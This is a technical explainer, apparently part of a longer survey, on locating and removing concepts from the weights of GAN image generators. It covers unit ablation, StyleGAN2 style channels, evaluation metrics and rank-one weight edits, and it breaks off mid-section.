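# Locating and Removing Concepts in the Weights of Generative Adversarial Networks

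## What a GAN stores, and what it means to remove a concept from it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. After training, people keep one of them, the generator G, which turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code z, into an image. The images it can produce depend on its weights θ, the millions of numbers set during training. For example, a generator trained on church photographs with watermarks will produce watermarks, and one trained on celebrity portraits will produce eyeglasses and beards.

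People sometimes want to stop a GAN from generating a concept, meaning any content a human can recognise, whether an object, a class, a facial feature, an identity or a recurring flaw. Since about 2018, researchers have looked for the parts of a generator responsible for a given concept and edited them to remove it. The edit can leave the concept in place. It can also cause collateral loss, meaning unwanted damage to image quality, variety or other concepts.

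### How training fills the weights

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. Alongside G they trained a discriminator, D, which takes an image and returns the estimated probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. Training pulls a single quantity in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

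The first average runs over training images x and the second over latent codes z. One step changes D's weights to raise V by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The next step changes G's weights to lower V. G affects only the second term, so it can lower V only by producing images that D scores as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Early in training, D confidently rejects G's images and G gets almost no gradient, so in practice they trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. With unlimited capacity, the game ends when G reproduces the training distribution and D returns 1/2 for every image.

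*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists the standard ways GAN training fails in practice, including mode collapse, where many different latent codes yield the same image. Any removal method that resumes adversarial training reintroduces that risk.

A GAN has no explicit representation of the distribution it samples from, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted. This makes removing a concept awkward, because the trained generator doesn't store a probability for "eyeglasses" that an engineer could set to zero. To estimate how often it produces eyeglasses, one has to sample a few thousand images and count.

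### From latent code to image

The generators in this literature are convolutional. Early layers turn the latent code into a coarse grid of numbers with many channels. Later layers combine neighbouring positions and enlarge the grid, and the last layer outputs the red, green and blue values of the image. Each channel of a layer's output is a two-dimensional map of activations, called a unit. A layer's weights form its kernel. If a layer has 512 input channels and 256 output channels, and combines 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, its kernel has 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, or about 1.2 million.

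We can split the generator at some layer, writing r = h(z) for everything up to the split and x = f(r) for the rest. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, pointed out that r must already contain whatever determines if a tree appears, because f has no other input. The open question is what form this information takes. They compared the 14 convolutional layers of a Progressive GAN, an older architecture. In the first layer, only two units matched anything nameable, and both tended to match ceilings. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours.

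*Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing* (Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko, 2020) found a similar order in a newer generator by shifting weights instead of reading activations. Shifts in early layers changed the overall geometry, those in middle layers changed parts of objects, and those in the last layers changed colour.

That newer generator is StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* and which most of the later editing work uses. Its convolutional layers start from a learned constant, the same for every image, rather than from the latent code z, as Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks*. A mapping network of fully connected layers turns z into an intermediate code w, in a space called W, where different features are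 less tangled than in z. At each layer, a learned linear map then turns w into a style, which consists of one scaling factor s_i for each input channel i.

Scaling a channel is the same as scaling the weights that read it. If θ_ijp is the kernel entry that connects input channel i to output channel j at kernel position p, the style changes it to

θ′_ijp = s_i · θ_ijp

and a second operation, demodulation, divides the result by its own size:

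θ″_ijp = θ′_ijp / √(Σ θ′_ijp² + ε)

where the sum runs over i and p, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first StyleGAN normalised the activations of each image directly, and blobs like water droplets turned up in most of its pictures. Moving the normalisation into the kernel got rid of them.

Halving every weight that feeds an output channel does almost nothing, because demodulation restores the scale. An edit has an effect mainly by changing those weights relative to one another. The effective kernel θ″ also differs from image to image because the styles depend on w, while the stored θ is fixed.

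A GAN makes an image in a single pass through the network, which is largely why people still use GANs. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, overtook them on quality after 2020 but are slower. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025), a large diffusion transformer with the usual 250 steps took about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. A GAN of the same width and depth takes about as long as one of those steps. GANs also need few parameters, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026). The smallest GAN in its comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, has 9.4 million, and diffusion models of similar quality have three to twelve times as many. That makes GANs suitable for phones, headsets and vehicles, where memory is limited and delays must be short. Engineers also compress trained diffusion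 models into GANs to make them faster, which *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes as a common technique.

### Four places to intervene

Suppose a face generator must stop producing eyeglasses. The simplest measure is to filter its outputs by running a classifier on every image and discarding those with glasses. This leaves the generator unchanged, so anyone who receives the weights can run them without the filter.

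Another option is to shift the latent code. The latent spaces of face GANs contain directions that correspond to smiles or glasses, so software can move each code in the direction that removes glasses before passing it to the generator. This works well for editing a picture, but it leaves the generator unchanged. The generator still draws glasses when given the original codes, so somebody has to apply the shift every time.

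A third option is to change activations while the generator runs. Bau and colleagues did this in 2018 by ablation, forcing chosen units to zero, and trees vanished from generated churches. Again the stored weights stay the same. The line is thin, though. If the same units go to zero at every position of every image, an engineer can get the effect permanently by zeroing the weights through which the next layer reads them, and the ablation has become a weight edit. (In StyleGAN2 the match is not exact, because demodulation then enlarges the weights that remain.)

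Changing the weights replaces θ with a new set that the generator applies to every latent code. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of a StyleGAN2 trained on churches, aiming to remove watermarks from every image it would generate rather than from one image at a time. The edited model is an ordinary file of weights that needs no filter or correction at run time, so its owner can publish or sell it without relying on recipients to leave a filter switched on.

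*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning more broadly, as any transformation that suppresses the target in the model's outputs while preserving the rest, including adjustments made during generation. This definition seems reasonable for a company that serves images from its own machines, but it is no longer adequate once the weights leave those machines.

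### Three senses of "locating"

Researchers mean different things when they say they have located a concept. *GAN Dissection* identifies a list of units. Bau and colleagues enlarged each unit's feature map to the size of the image and measured how well its active area overlapped the area that a separate segmentation network had labelled "table" or "tree". In one layer of a dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. These matches are correlations, so Bau and colleagues needed ablation to show that a unit causes the object to appear.

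*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* locates a concept in one input-output association inside one layer. Bau and colleagues treated the layer's weight matrix W as a memory of key-value pairs, v ≈ Wk. The key k is the vector of features arriving at one position, and the value v is the pattern that the layer writes there. For the layer size given above, k has 512 entries and v has 2,304. Similar keys occur at similar places in many images, such as the tops of towers, so changing the value that one key retrieves changes all the towers. The concept is identified by a layer and a key, and the key need not correspond to any unit.

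Cherepkov and colleagues looked for directions in the generator's parameter space, where each point is one complete setting of the weights. A direction is a vector ξ in this space, and it is useful if moving from G_θ(z) to G_{θ+tξ}(z) has the same recognisable effect for every z, such as larger wheels on every car. The number t controls how strong the effect is. A direction can involve every weight in the network, but a vector with millions of entries was too large to learn, so Cherepkov and colleagues searched one layer at a time. *Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) obtained a direction across the whole generator with less computation, by fine-tuning a copy on images that contain the concept and taking the difference between the two sets of weights. This was a step towards its method of retraining the generator away from that copy. "Locating" is a loose word for finding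 a direction, because a direction gives a way to change the weights but very little information about where in the network the concept sits.

### Deleting data or preventing an output

"Unlearning" can mean removing the influence of particular training examples or removing a concept from a model's outputs. In the first sense, which is that of classical machine unlearning, someone might ask for their photographs to be deleted, and the ideal result is a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without them. In the second, the generator should stop producing watermarks, for example, regardless of which training images it learned them from. Feng and colleagues argue that for generative models, similarity to the weights of a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for suppressing a kind of output.

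An experiment by Tiwary and colleagues supports them. They retrained StyleGAN2 from scratch on AFHQ, a set of animal faces, with every dog removed. The number of generated images that a classifier labelled "dog" fell by 86%. When they did the same for the digit 1 in a set of handwritten digits, the number labelled "1" fell by 98.8%. Some of the remaining "dog" images probably show other animals that the classifier mislabelled. Retraining without a concept does not guarantee a perfect score on this measure, and a method that only suppresses outputs can in principle score higher.

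Retraining is often impossible because people who want to change a generator usually obtained it already trained. Whoever trained it keeps the training images, sometimes for privacy reasons. Even with the images, retraining takes a lot of computation. When Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 face photographs, the discriminator processed 25 million images.

The usual workaround is to use examples produced by the generator itself. Tiwary and colleagues generated 1,000 images and used a classifier, in place of a human, to sort them into negative samples, which contain the concept, and positive samples, which do not. Although their benchmark datasets are public, they used the original images only for scoring, not for unlearning.

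A concept is harder to remove when it overlaps with others. Each handwritten digit belongs to only one class, so a generator can stop producing nines without changing its fours. Facial features, however, often occur together. In the celebrity photographs, beards are correlated with gender, so a generator modified to avoid beards may also stop producing men.

### Four measures

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, passed each set through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of its last pooling layer. They then computed the mean m and the covariance matrix C of those activations for each set, using 50,000 generated images:

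FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. So FID rises when the generated images' average features move away from those of the real images, and also when the generated images lose variety. Lower is better, although Karras and colleagues warn that FID is more sensitive to texture than to shape. After a removal, the right comparison is with the training data minus the concept, since a generator that no longer draws dogs should differ from a dataset that includes them.

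LPIPS compares two single images, for instance the pictures that one latent code gives before and after an edit. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined it as follows:

1. Run both images through a classifier network and keep the activations of several layers.
2. At each position, scale the vector of channel activations to length one.
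3. Multiply each channel by a learned weight.
4. Take the squared distance between the two images' vectors, average it over positions, and add up the layers.

They fitted the channel weights to human judgements, drawn from a collection of 484,000, about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even without the fitting, classifier networks agreed with people 67 to 69% of the time, against 63% for plain pixel distance. People agreed with one another only 74% of the time, so the networks closed 4 to 6 points of the 11-point gap between pixel distance and people.

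Percentage of Un-Learning, or PUL, counts how much of the concept has gone. Tiwary and colleagues drew 15,000 images from the generator before the edit and 15,000 after it, and had a classifier count the negative ones:

PUL = (N_before − N_after) / N_before × 100

If 3,000 of 15,000 images show eyeglasses before the edit and 300 of 15,000 do after it, PUL is (3,000 − 300) / 3,000 × 100 = 90%, and 2% of the images still show eyeglasses. A rarer concept that drops from 150 images to 15 also has a PUL of 90%, but only 0.1% of the images still show it.

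Ret-FID is the FID between the edited generator's images and those of a generator retrained from scratch on data without the concept, so it measures how close the edit came to the result of retraining. Computing it requires the training data to produce the retrained generator. Researchers can therefore report it on benchmarks, but someone editing a downloaded generator without its training data cannot compute it.

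## Finding the units that draw an object, and switching them off

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues looked for the units that make a generator draw a particular kind of object, such as a tree. They studied Progressive GANs trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. They scored each unit by how well its activity matched the object, forced sets of units on or off to see how the image changed, and then searched for a small set with a large effect.

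### Matching a unit to an object

A unit's map is much coarser than the image. In layer 4 of these generators it has 8 × 8 values, and the image has 256 × 256 pixels. After enlarging the map, Bau and colleagues counted the unit as active at every pixel where the value exceeded a threshold t. To score the overlap with the area that the segmentation network labelled as a class c, they divided the intersection of the two areas by their union:

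IoU(u, c) = E|A_u ∩ M_c| / E|A_u ∪ M_c|

Here A_u is the area where unit u is active, M_c is the area labelled c, the bars denote a pixel count, and E is the average over latent codes. Suppose a unit is active on 3,000 pixels of an average image, tables cover 4,000, and the two areas overlap on 2,000. Then the union is 5,000 pixels, and the IoU is 2,000/5,000 = 0.4.

The threshold t affects the score, so they chose it separately for each unit and class, using other images. They picked the t that maximized the mutual information between the two masks divided by their joint entropy. A unit counted as matching a class if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and the two masks agreed on more than 75% of pixels.

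One unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched differed in colour, shape, material and viewpoint. The best-known sofa unit in the living-room generator scored 0.29, and 64 other units in its layer matched sofas. These scores look low because each value in an 8 × 8 map covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, which is too coarse to follow the outline of a sofa.

### Forcing units on and off

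A high IoU doesn't show that a unit draws anything. Two units can be active in the same places because both depend on the same earlier activations, even if only one affects the tree pixels. An object may also depend on several units together, which scoring each unit separately can't show.

Bau and colleagues therefore intervened in the middle of the generator. For a set of units U, they produced one image with those units forced to zero, x_off, and another with them forced to a high constant, x_on. The constant k for each unit is its average activation at places where the class appears. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the class the segmentation network then finds:

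δ(U → c) = E[M_c(x_on)] − E[M_c(x_off)]

M_c is now 1 at a pixel labelled c and 0 elsewhere, and the average is over latent codes and positions. Dividing by the class's usual share of pixels makes rare and common classes comparable. For example, if trees cover 10% of the image normally, 16% with the units on and 4% with them off, the normalised effect is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.10 = 1.2.

The next problem is choosing U. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with a mask α, which gives each unit a number between 0 and 1. The two images become

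x_off = f((1 − α) ⊙ r)
x_on = f(α ⊙ k + (1 − α) ⊙ r)

where r is the layer's output, f is the rest of the generator, and ⊙ multiplies each unit by its own number. During the search, these changes apply only at sampled positions. The search goes as follows:

1. Set each α_u to the unit's IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit.
2. Adjust α by gradient descent to minimise −δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂, keeping every component between 0 and 1.
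3. Keep the 20 largest components and set the others to zero.

The second term in step 2 is an L2 penalty, which grows with the length of α, so a unit keeps a large value only if it contributes to the effect. The penalty discourages large sets of units but doesn't fix their size, so step 3 applies a cut-off. A door never appears in most parts of a church photograph, so random positions would mostly be useless for rare objects like this. Half the sampled positions therefore contained the object, and the other half were places where it would appear if every unit were set to k.

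When Bau and colleagues ablated larger and larger sets of units in the church generator, ablating units chosen for their causal effect removed more trees than ablating the same number chosen by IoU. Choosing by IoU alone still works fairly well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, which removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood, so the activations already contained parts of the building that the trees had hidden.

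For someone who wants to remove trees entirely, though, 53.3% is a modest result. It is also based on pixels, whereas PUL is based on images. Shrinking a tree to half its size lowers the pixel count, but a classifier may still label the image "tree".

### Objects that go and objects that only shrink

In the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues picked a separate set of 20 units, out of the 512 in a layer, for each of five kinds of object, and tested each set on 1,000 random images. Ablation removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs became smaller and sparser and rarely disappeared.

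How easily an object could be removed also depended on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank, and in others something similar, such as a painting, replaced them.

Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when nearly all the training images contain it. Chairs help define a conference room, and nearly every bedroom has a window. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, for example by training generators on rooms with and without chairs. Another possible explanation is that they ablated only 20 units for each object, although some objects, such as sofas, match many more. Ablating 20 chair units may leave others working.

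A more recent experiment on faces suggests that it matters whether the generator can draw something plausible instead. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained a small convolutional GAN of an older type, with 1,987 filters that each produce one unit. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each filter contributes to every pixel of 32 generated faces. The method removes filters in many random orders and averages the change in the image when a given filter is removed, which accounts for which other filters are still present. They then grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups without retraining.

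Removing the brown-hair group made people blond, and removing the blond-hair group made them brunette. Removing the teeth group turned an open smile into a convincing closed-lip smile. But when Dixit and colleagues removed the groups for both eyes and teeth, a dark patch appeared where the eyes should have been. They proposed that hair colour and teeth have natural substitutes, while eyes do not.

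This is close to the idea of choice in *GAN Dissection*, since the training photographs include many closed mouths but hardly any faces without eyes. However, the conference-room generator kept drawing chairs, so the concept was not removed. The face generator lost the eyes but drew nothing believable in their place, which is collateral loss. The evidence on faces is a few example images from a simple network, so it shows that both outcomes can happen but not how often.

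### Doors and context

Forcing units on shows how much an object depends on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in the church generator and set them to their usual door values at a single position. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and angle suited the wall. It worked best where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door.

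Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers. It peaked around layer 12 and affected the final features more near buildings than near trees or sky. The door units therefore only partly determine whether a door appears. Later layers combine their activations with those of other units nearby, and can cancel the effect. They could not explain how this cancelling works.

### Removing a recurring flaw

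The most useful ablation in *GAN Dissection* switched off units that were most active in images with visible defects. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and flagged the units whose images looked broken. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes and required neither a segmentation network nor a search.

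Ablating these units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were ablated. People preferred the repaired images to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, and preferred the randomly ablated images to the originals in 49.9%.

These FID values were computed on 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the flagged units, so the images were worse than the generator's average output and left more to repair. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an extended abstract of the same work, reports a fall from 52.87 to 32.11, and a value of 52.27 when random units were switched off instead. Its absolute values differ, but its relative improvement of 39% is similar to the 37% here.

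They also tried to automate the inspection. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed the FID between those and real photographs. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged. Ablating the worst-scoring units also repaired images, so the score can save some manual work.

Comparison with random units is still a standard check. *OrthoEraser* (2026), which removes sensitive content from text-to-image models, compares its chosen neurons with a random set of the same size. Suppressing the chosen neurons cut detections of sensitive content to 5, while suppressing the random set reduced them far less. Amplifying the chosen neurons made sensitive content more likely, much as forcing door units on adds doors.

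### When an ablation is a weight edit

An engineer can make an ablation permanent by editing the weights, and in a plain convolution the match is exact. Output channel j of such a layer is

y_j = b_j + Σ_i K_ij ∗ x_i

where x_i is the map of input unit i, K_ij is the slice of the kernel that connects it to output j, b_j is a bias, and ∗ is convolution. If x_u is zero everywhere, its term drops out of every y_j. Setting K_uj to zero for every j removes exactly the same terms. In a layer with 512 inputs, 256 outputs and 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, ablating 20 units amounts to zeroing 20 × 256 × 9 = 46,080 weights, or 3.9% of the kernel. Partial ablation works the same way, since multiplying a map by 1 − α_u is the same as multiplying its slices by 1 − α_u.

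Zeroing the kernel weights that read a unit has the same effect as ablating the unit's map only under three conditions. The ablation must cover the whole map, because a convolution uses the same weights at every position and can't ignore a unit only in the left half of the image. The edit must cover every layer that reads the unit. Nothing may mix the channels between the ablated map and the kernel. Progressive GAN, for example, rescales all the channels at each position together. If that step comes after the ablated map, zeroing the map enlarges the other channels, while zeroing the kernel weights does not.

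In StyleGAN2 the mismatch comes from demodulation, which divides the style-scaled weights of each output channel j by σ_j, the square root of the sum of their squares over all input channels. Zeroing the feature map of unit u doesn't change σ_j, but zeroing the weights applied to that map reduces σ_j, so the remaining weights are larger after the division. If the removed channels account for a share q of the sum of squares, the remaining weights grow by a factor of about 1/√(1 − q).

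If all 512 channels contribute equally, removing 20 gives q = 3.9% and the surviving weights grow by 2%, which hardly matters. But Karras and colleagues noted that styles can amplify some channels by a factor of ten or more. If the 20 removed channels have styles ten times as large as the rest, and weights of similar size, q is about 80% and the surviving weights more than double. The weight edit therefore differs most from the ablation for units that are especially important in some images.

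An engineer can get a closer match by zeroing the weights and bias that produce channel u instead of the weights that take it as input. StyleGAN2 demodulates each output channel separately, so the other channels keep their weights. It still adds random noise to channel u after the convolution, and an exact edit would have to suppress that too.

Unit ablation can be made permanent, so it is a fair baseline for other weight edits. In 2020, Bau, Liu and colleagues compared it with their own method for removing watermarks.

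### Single style channels

StyleGAN2's styles can also be used as controls. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the individual scaling factors s_i, which they called style channels. A generator of 1024 × 1024 images has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 scale the units inside the network and 3,040 belong to the layers that convert activations to colours. Setting a style to zero in every image has the same effect as zeroing the weights applied to that channel, including the change in σ_j. Setting it to other values can turn a feature down without switching it off.

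Wu and colleagues trained predictors to estimate how well each kind of code separates facial attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, style channels scored 0.75 on whether each channel controls at most one attribute, compared with 0.54 for the intermediate code w. They scored 0.87 on whether at most one channel controls each attribute, compared with 0.57 for w.

To find the channel for an attribute, the researchers collected 1,000 generated faces that clearly showed it. They ranked channels by how far each one's average style value in those faces was from its average over all faces, relative to its variation among the 1,000. Because this ranking, like IoU, measures correlation, they checked the top 30 channels by changing each one and looking at the result.

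For 16 of 26 attributes, researchers found at least one channel that changed the attribute cleanly. Smiling and grey hair each had one channel, eyeglasses had four, and bangs had eight, each for a different hairstyle. The only channel for black hair also controlled blond hair, which had a second channel. Fixing the shared channel at one value to remove blond hair would therefore also affect black hair.

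The ranking found no clean channel for the other ten attributes. Many of these vary together with other attributes in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling, and looking young does with having no wrinkles, glasses or grey hair. For two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, the ranking missed clean controls that another method found by looking for channels active in one region of the face.

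Wu and colleagues used these channels to edit pictures one at a time. To make such an edit permanent, an engineer could change the linear map that computes the styles from w, setting one channel's row to zeros and its bias to the desired constant. Every image would then use the same value for that channel. Removing eyeglasses this way would mean fixing at least four channels, and the published tests don't show how many glasses would remain.

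*FairStyle* (2022) starts with the causal test. It raises and lowers each style channel by a fixed amount in 128 generated images, then selects the channel that most changes a classifier's score for an attribute such as eyeglasses. It doesn't need a segmentation network.

Single channels did less well in later tests. In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to add a given attribute to 3,000 faces that lacked it. They used either the top channel from *StyleSpace Analysis* or a "control unit" of several style channels and the maps they scale. An edit succeeded if it raised a classifier's score for the attribute by a set amount before the face stopped looking realistic. They also measured how much of the pixel change fell inside the intended region.

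| Attribute added | Success, one channel | Success, control unit | Change inside the region, one channel | Change inside the region, control unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 78% | 97% | 77% | 91% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 84% | 93% | 31% | 58% |
| Black hair | 58% | 84% | 78% | 86% |

The eyebrow result matters most for anyone who wants a clean edit, because more than two thirds of the change from the single channel fell outside the eyebrows. Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to the shape of the maps. A channel for goatees may be active over only part of the chin, so turning it up gives an incomplete goatee. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) also reported that single channels were insufficient for whole attributes, and that with several channels it is hard to choose how many to change and by how much. These tests added or changed attributes,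 and removing one could be easier or harder.

Demodulation may be part of the problem. Each style appears in σ_j for every output channel, so changing one style also rescales the weights for all the other input channels. *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (2020) argues that this entangles the style channels, and proposes a different way of applying styles that keeps them separate.

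### Concepts without a label, and concepts without a unit

The search in *GAN Dissection* can only find what the segmentation network can label. To see how much it misses, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator by looking at the images that activated it most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word. The automatic method confidently labeled 154 of these but not the other 47. One of the 47 responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, for which the segmentation network had no class.

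The network makes mistakes on familiar objects too. On its own benchmark, its average IoU for objects was 23.4%. Distorted images cause more errors. In an older bedroom generator, the network labelled some units "sky" and "ground" until Bau and colleagues excluded the units that produced unrealistic pictures.

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) grouped channels without using labels. They generated two images, replaced one channel's activations in the first with those from the second, and recorded which pixels changed. They averaged these changes over many pairs to map the channel's influence, then grouped channels with similar maps. In simple face generators, this produced three groups, roughly corresponding to background, face and hair. These groups are much broader than a concept like "eyeglasses", so the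 method is less precise than those that use labels.

Their choice of replacement also matters. A unit may rarely output zero when the generator runs normally, so forcing it to zero can push later layers into states that never occurred in training. The damage then looks like evidence about the concept, but it is partly an effect of the intervention. Borrowing activations from another image keeps each group within its normal range. Another common alternative, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, is mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average value instead of zero.

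A harder problem for unit ablation is that a concept need not have its own units. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found a unit that matched parts of windows so well that its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. But large windows often appeared in images where the unit was inactive, presumably because other units can draw them. Besserve and colleagues suggested that single channels may be the wrong level of description, and that only groups of channels have a meaning of their own. In two of their larger generators, they had to change channels in two successive layers to get a clear effect, whereas *GAN Dissection* searched one layer at a time.

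Recent interpretability research usually handles mixed units, which respond to several concepts, by training a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a way to extract single-concept features from mixed units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that longer lists yielded more such features, in models that take images as input but do not generate them. In a GAN, switching off one of these features would mean changing many units by amounts that depend on the image. Zeroing a fixed slice of a kernel can't reproduce those changes, so that simple weight edit could not make the ablation permanent.

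## Changing one association in one layer

Ablation acts on whole units, which often don't match a single concept. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) edits a combination of units instead. Bau and colleagues picked one layer and changed its response to one pattern of input features, such as the pattern that occurs where a watermark appears. They used a rank-one update, which adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to the layer's weight matrix. The row vector sets which inputs the edit affects, and the column vector sets how the output changes.

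### The layer as a memory

In the key-value view, the layer's matrix W turns each key k, the input features at one position, into a value v = Wk, the 3 × 3 pattern of output features around that position. For a layer with 512 input and 256 output channels, W is the kernel rearranged into 2,304 rows and 512 columns, so the computation stays the same.

Using a matrix as a memory is an idea from the early 1970s. It is simplest when every key has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. The matrix is then a sum of products:

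W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₂ returns exactly v₂, because k₂ is perpendicular to every other key, which makes the other terms zero. Adding a new pair, v\*k\*ᵀ, doesn't change what the stored keys return as long as k\* is perpendicular to all of them.

But a matrix with 512 columns can store only 512 such keys, and a layer with 32 × 32 positions receives 1,024 keys from a single image. The keys in a real generator therefore overlap, and the matrix can only approximate the values. The best matrix, W₀, minimises the total squared error, Σ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖².

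### Deriving the update

Let the columns of K be the keys and the columns of V the values. W₀ then satisfies the standard equation for a least-squares fit:

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

Suppose someone wants the key k\* to have a new value v\*, with as little error as possible elsewhere. The new matrix must minimise ‖V − WK‖² subject to Wk\* = v\*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write out the solution in full. They introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the value:

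L(W, Λ) = ½‖WK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Wk\* − v\*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse,

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement W₁k\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C measures how strongly each pair of input units tends to be active together across all the keys. It depends only on the generator, so an engineer can compute it once and reuse it for every edit. The direction d = C⁻¹k\* depends on C and the key to be edited, but not on the new value. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, divided by a number that makes the edit exact at k\*.

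The edit changes the value for any other key k by Λ(dᵀk), so it has no effect on keys perpendicular to d. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight in d of any feature of k\* that is also present at most other positions, so the edit changes the values at those positions less.

The derivation assumes that W₀ is the best fit to some set of stored pairs, which adversarial training does not guarantee. But the same formula follows without that assumption if we minimise the change in the layer's outputs, ‖(W − W₀)K‖², under the same constraint. The update therefore gives k\* its new value with the smallest total squared change in the layer's outputs over a sample of keys. These keys can come from images the generator produces, so the edit needs no training data.

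### A worked example

In this example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The stored keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W₀ is the identity matrix, so each key's value equals the key. The aim is to change the value of k\* = (1, 0) to zero.

1. Summing the products of the keys with themselves gives C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].
2. Its inverse is ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so the direction is d = C⁻¹k\* = (2/3, −1/3).
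3. The value has to change by (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0). Dividing by dᵀk\* = 2/3 gives Λ = (−1.5, 0).
4. Adding Λdᵀ to the identity gives W₁ = [[0, 0.5], [0, 1]].

Using k\* as the direction instead gives the matrix [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. This is the identity with its first column set to zero, so in this example the edit is the same as ablating the first input unit.

| Key | Original value | After the update along C⁻¹k\* | After the update along k\* |
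|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both updates set the value of k\* to zero. The update along C⁻¹k\* changes each of the other two values by 0.5, so the total squared change is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The update along k\* leaves the value of (0, 1) unchanged but changes the value of (1, 1) by 1, so the total squared change is 1.

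Someone removing a concept doesn't always want the smaller total. Suppose the first feature represents watermark text and (1, 1) is a place with text over a wall. The update along C⁻¹k\* leaves half the text there and adds a little text to plain wall. The formula treats every stored key except k\* as something to preserve, including keys that contain part of the concept, so much depends on whether k\* represents the concept everywhere it occurs.

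The simpler direction, k\* without C, is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) uses it as a baseline for suppressing a class in an image classifier, by pushing the score for that class to a large negative number.

### Nonlinear layers and larger regions

In StyleGAN2 a layer also applies styles, demodulation, a bias and a nonlinear activation, so its output isn't simply Wk and the formula for Λ no longer applies. Bau and colleagues kept the direction d and found Λ by gradient descent:

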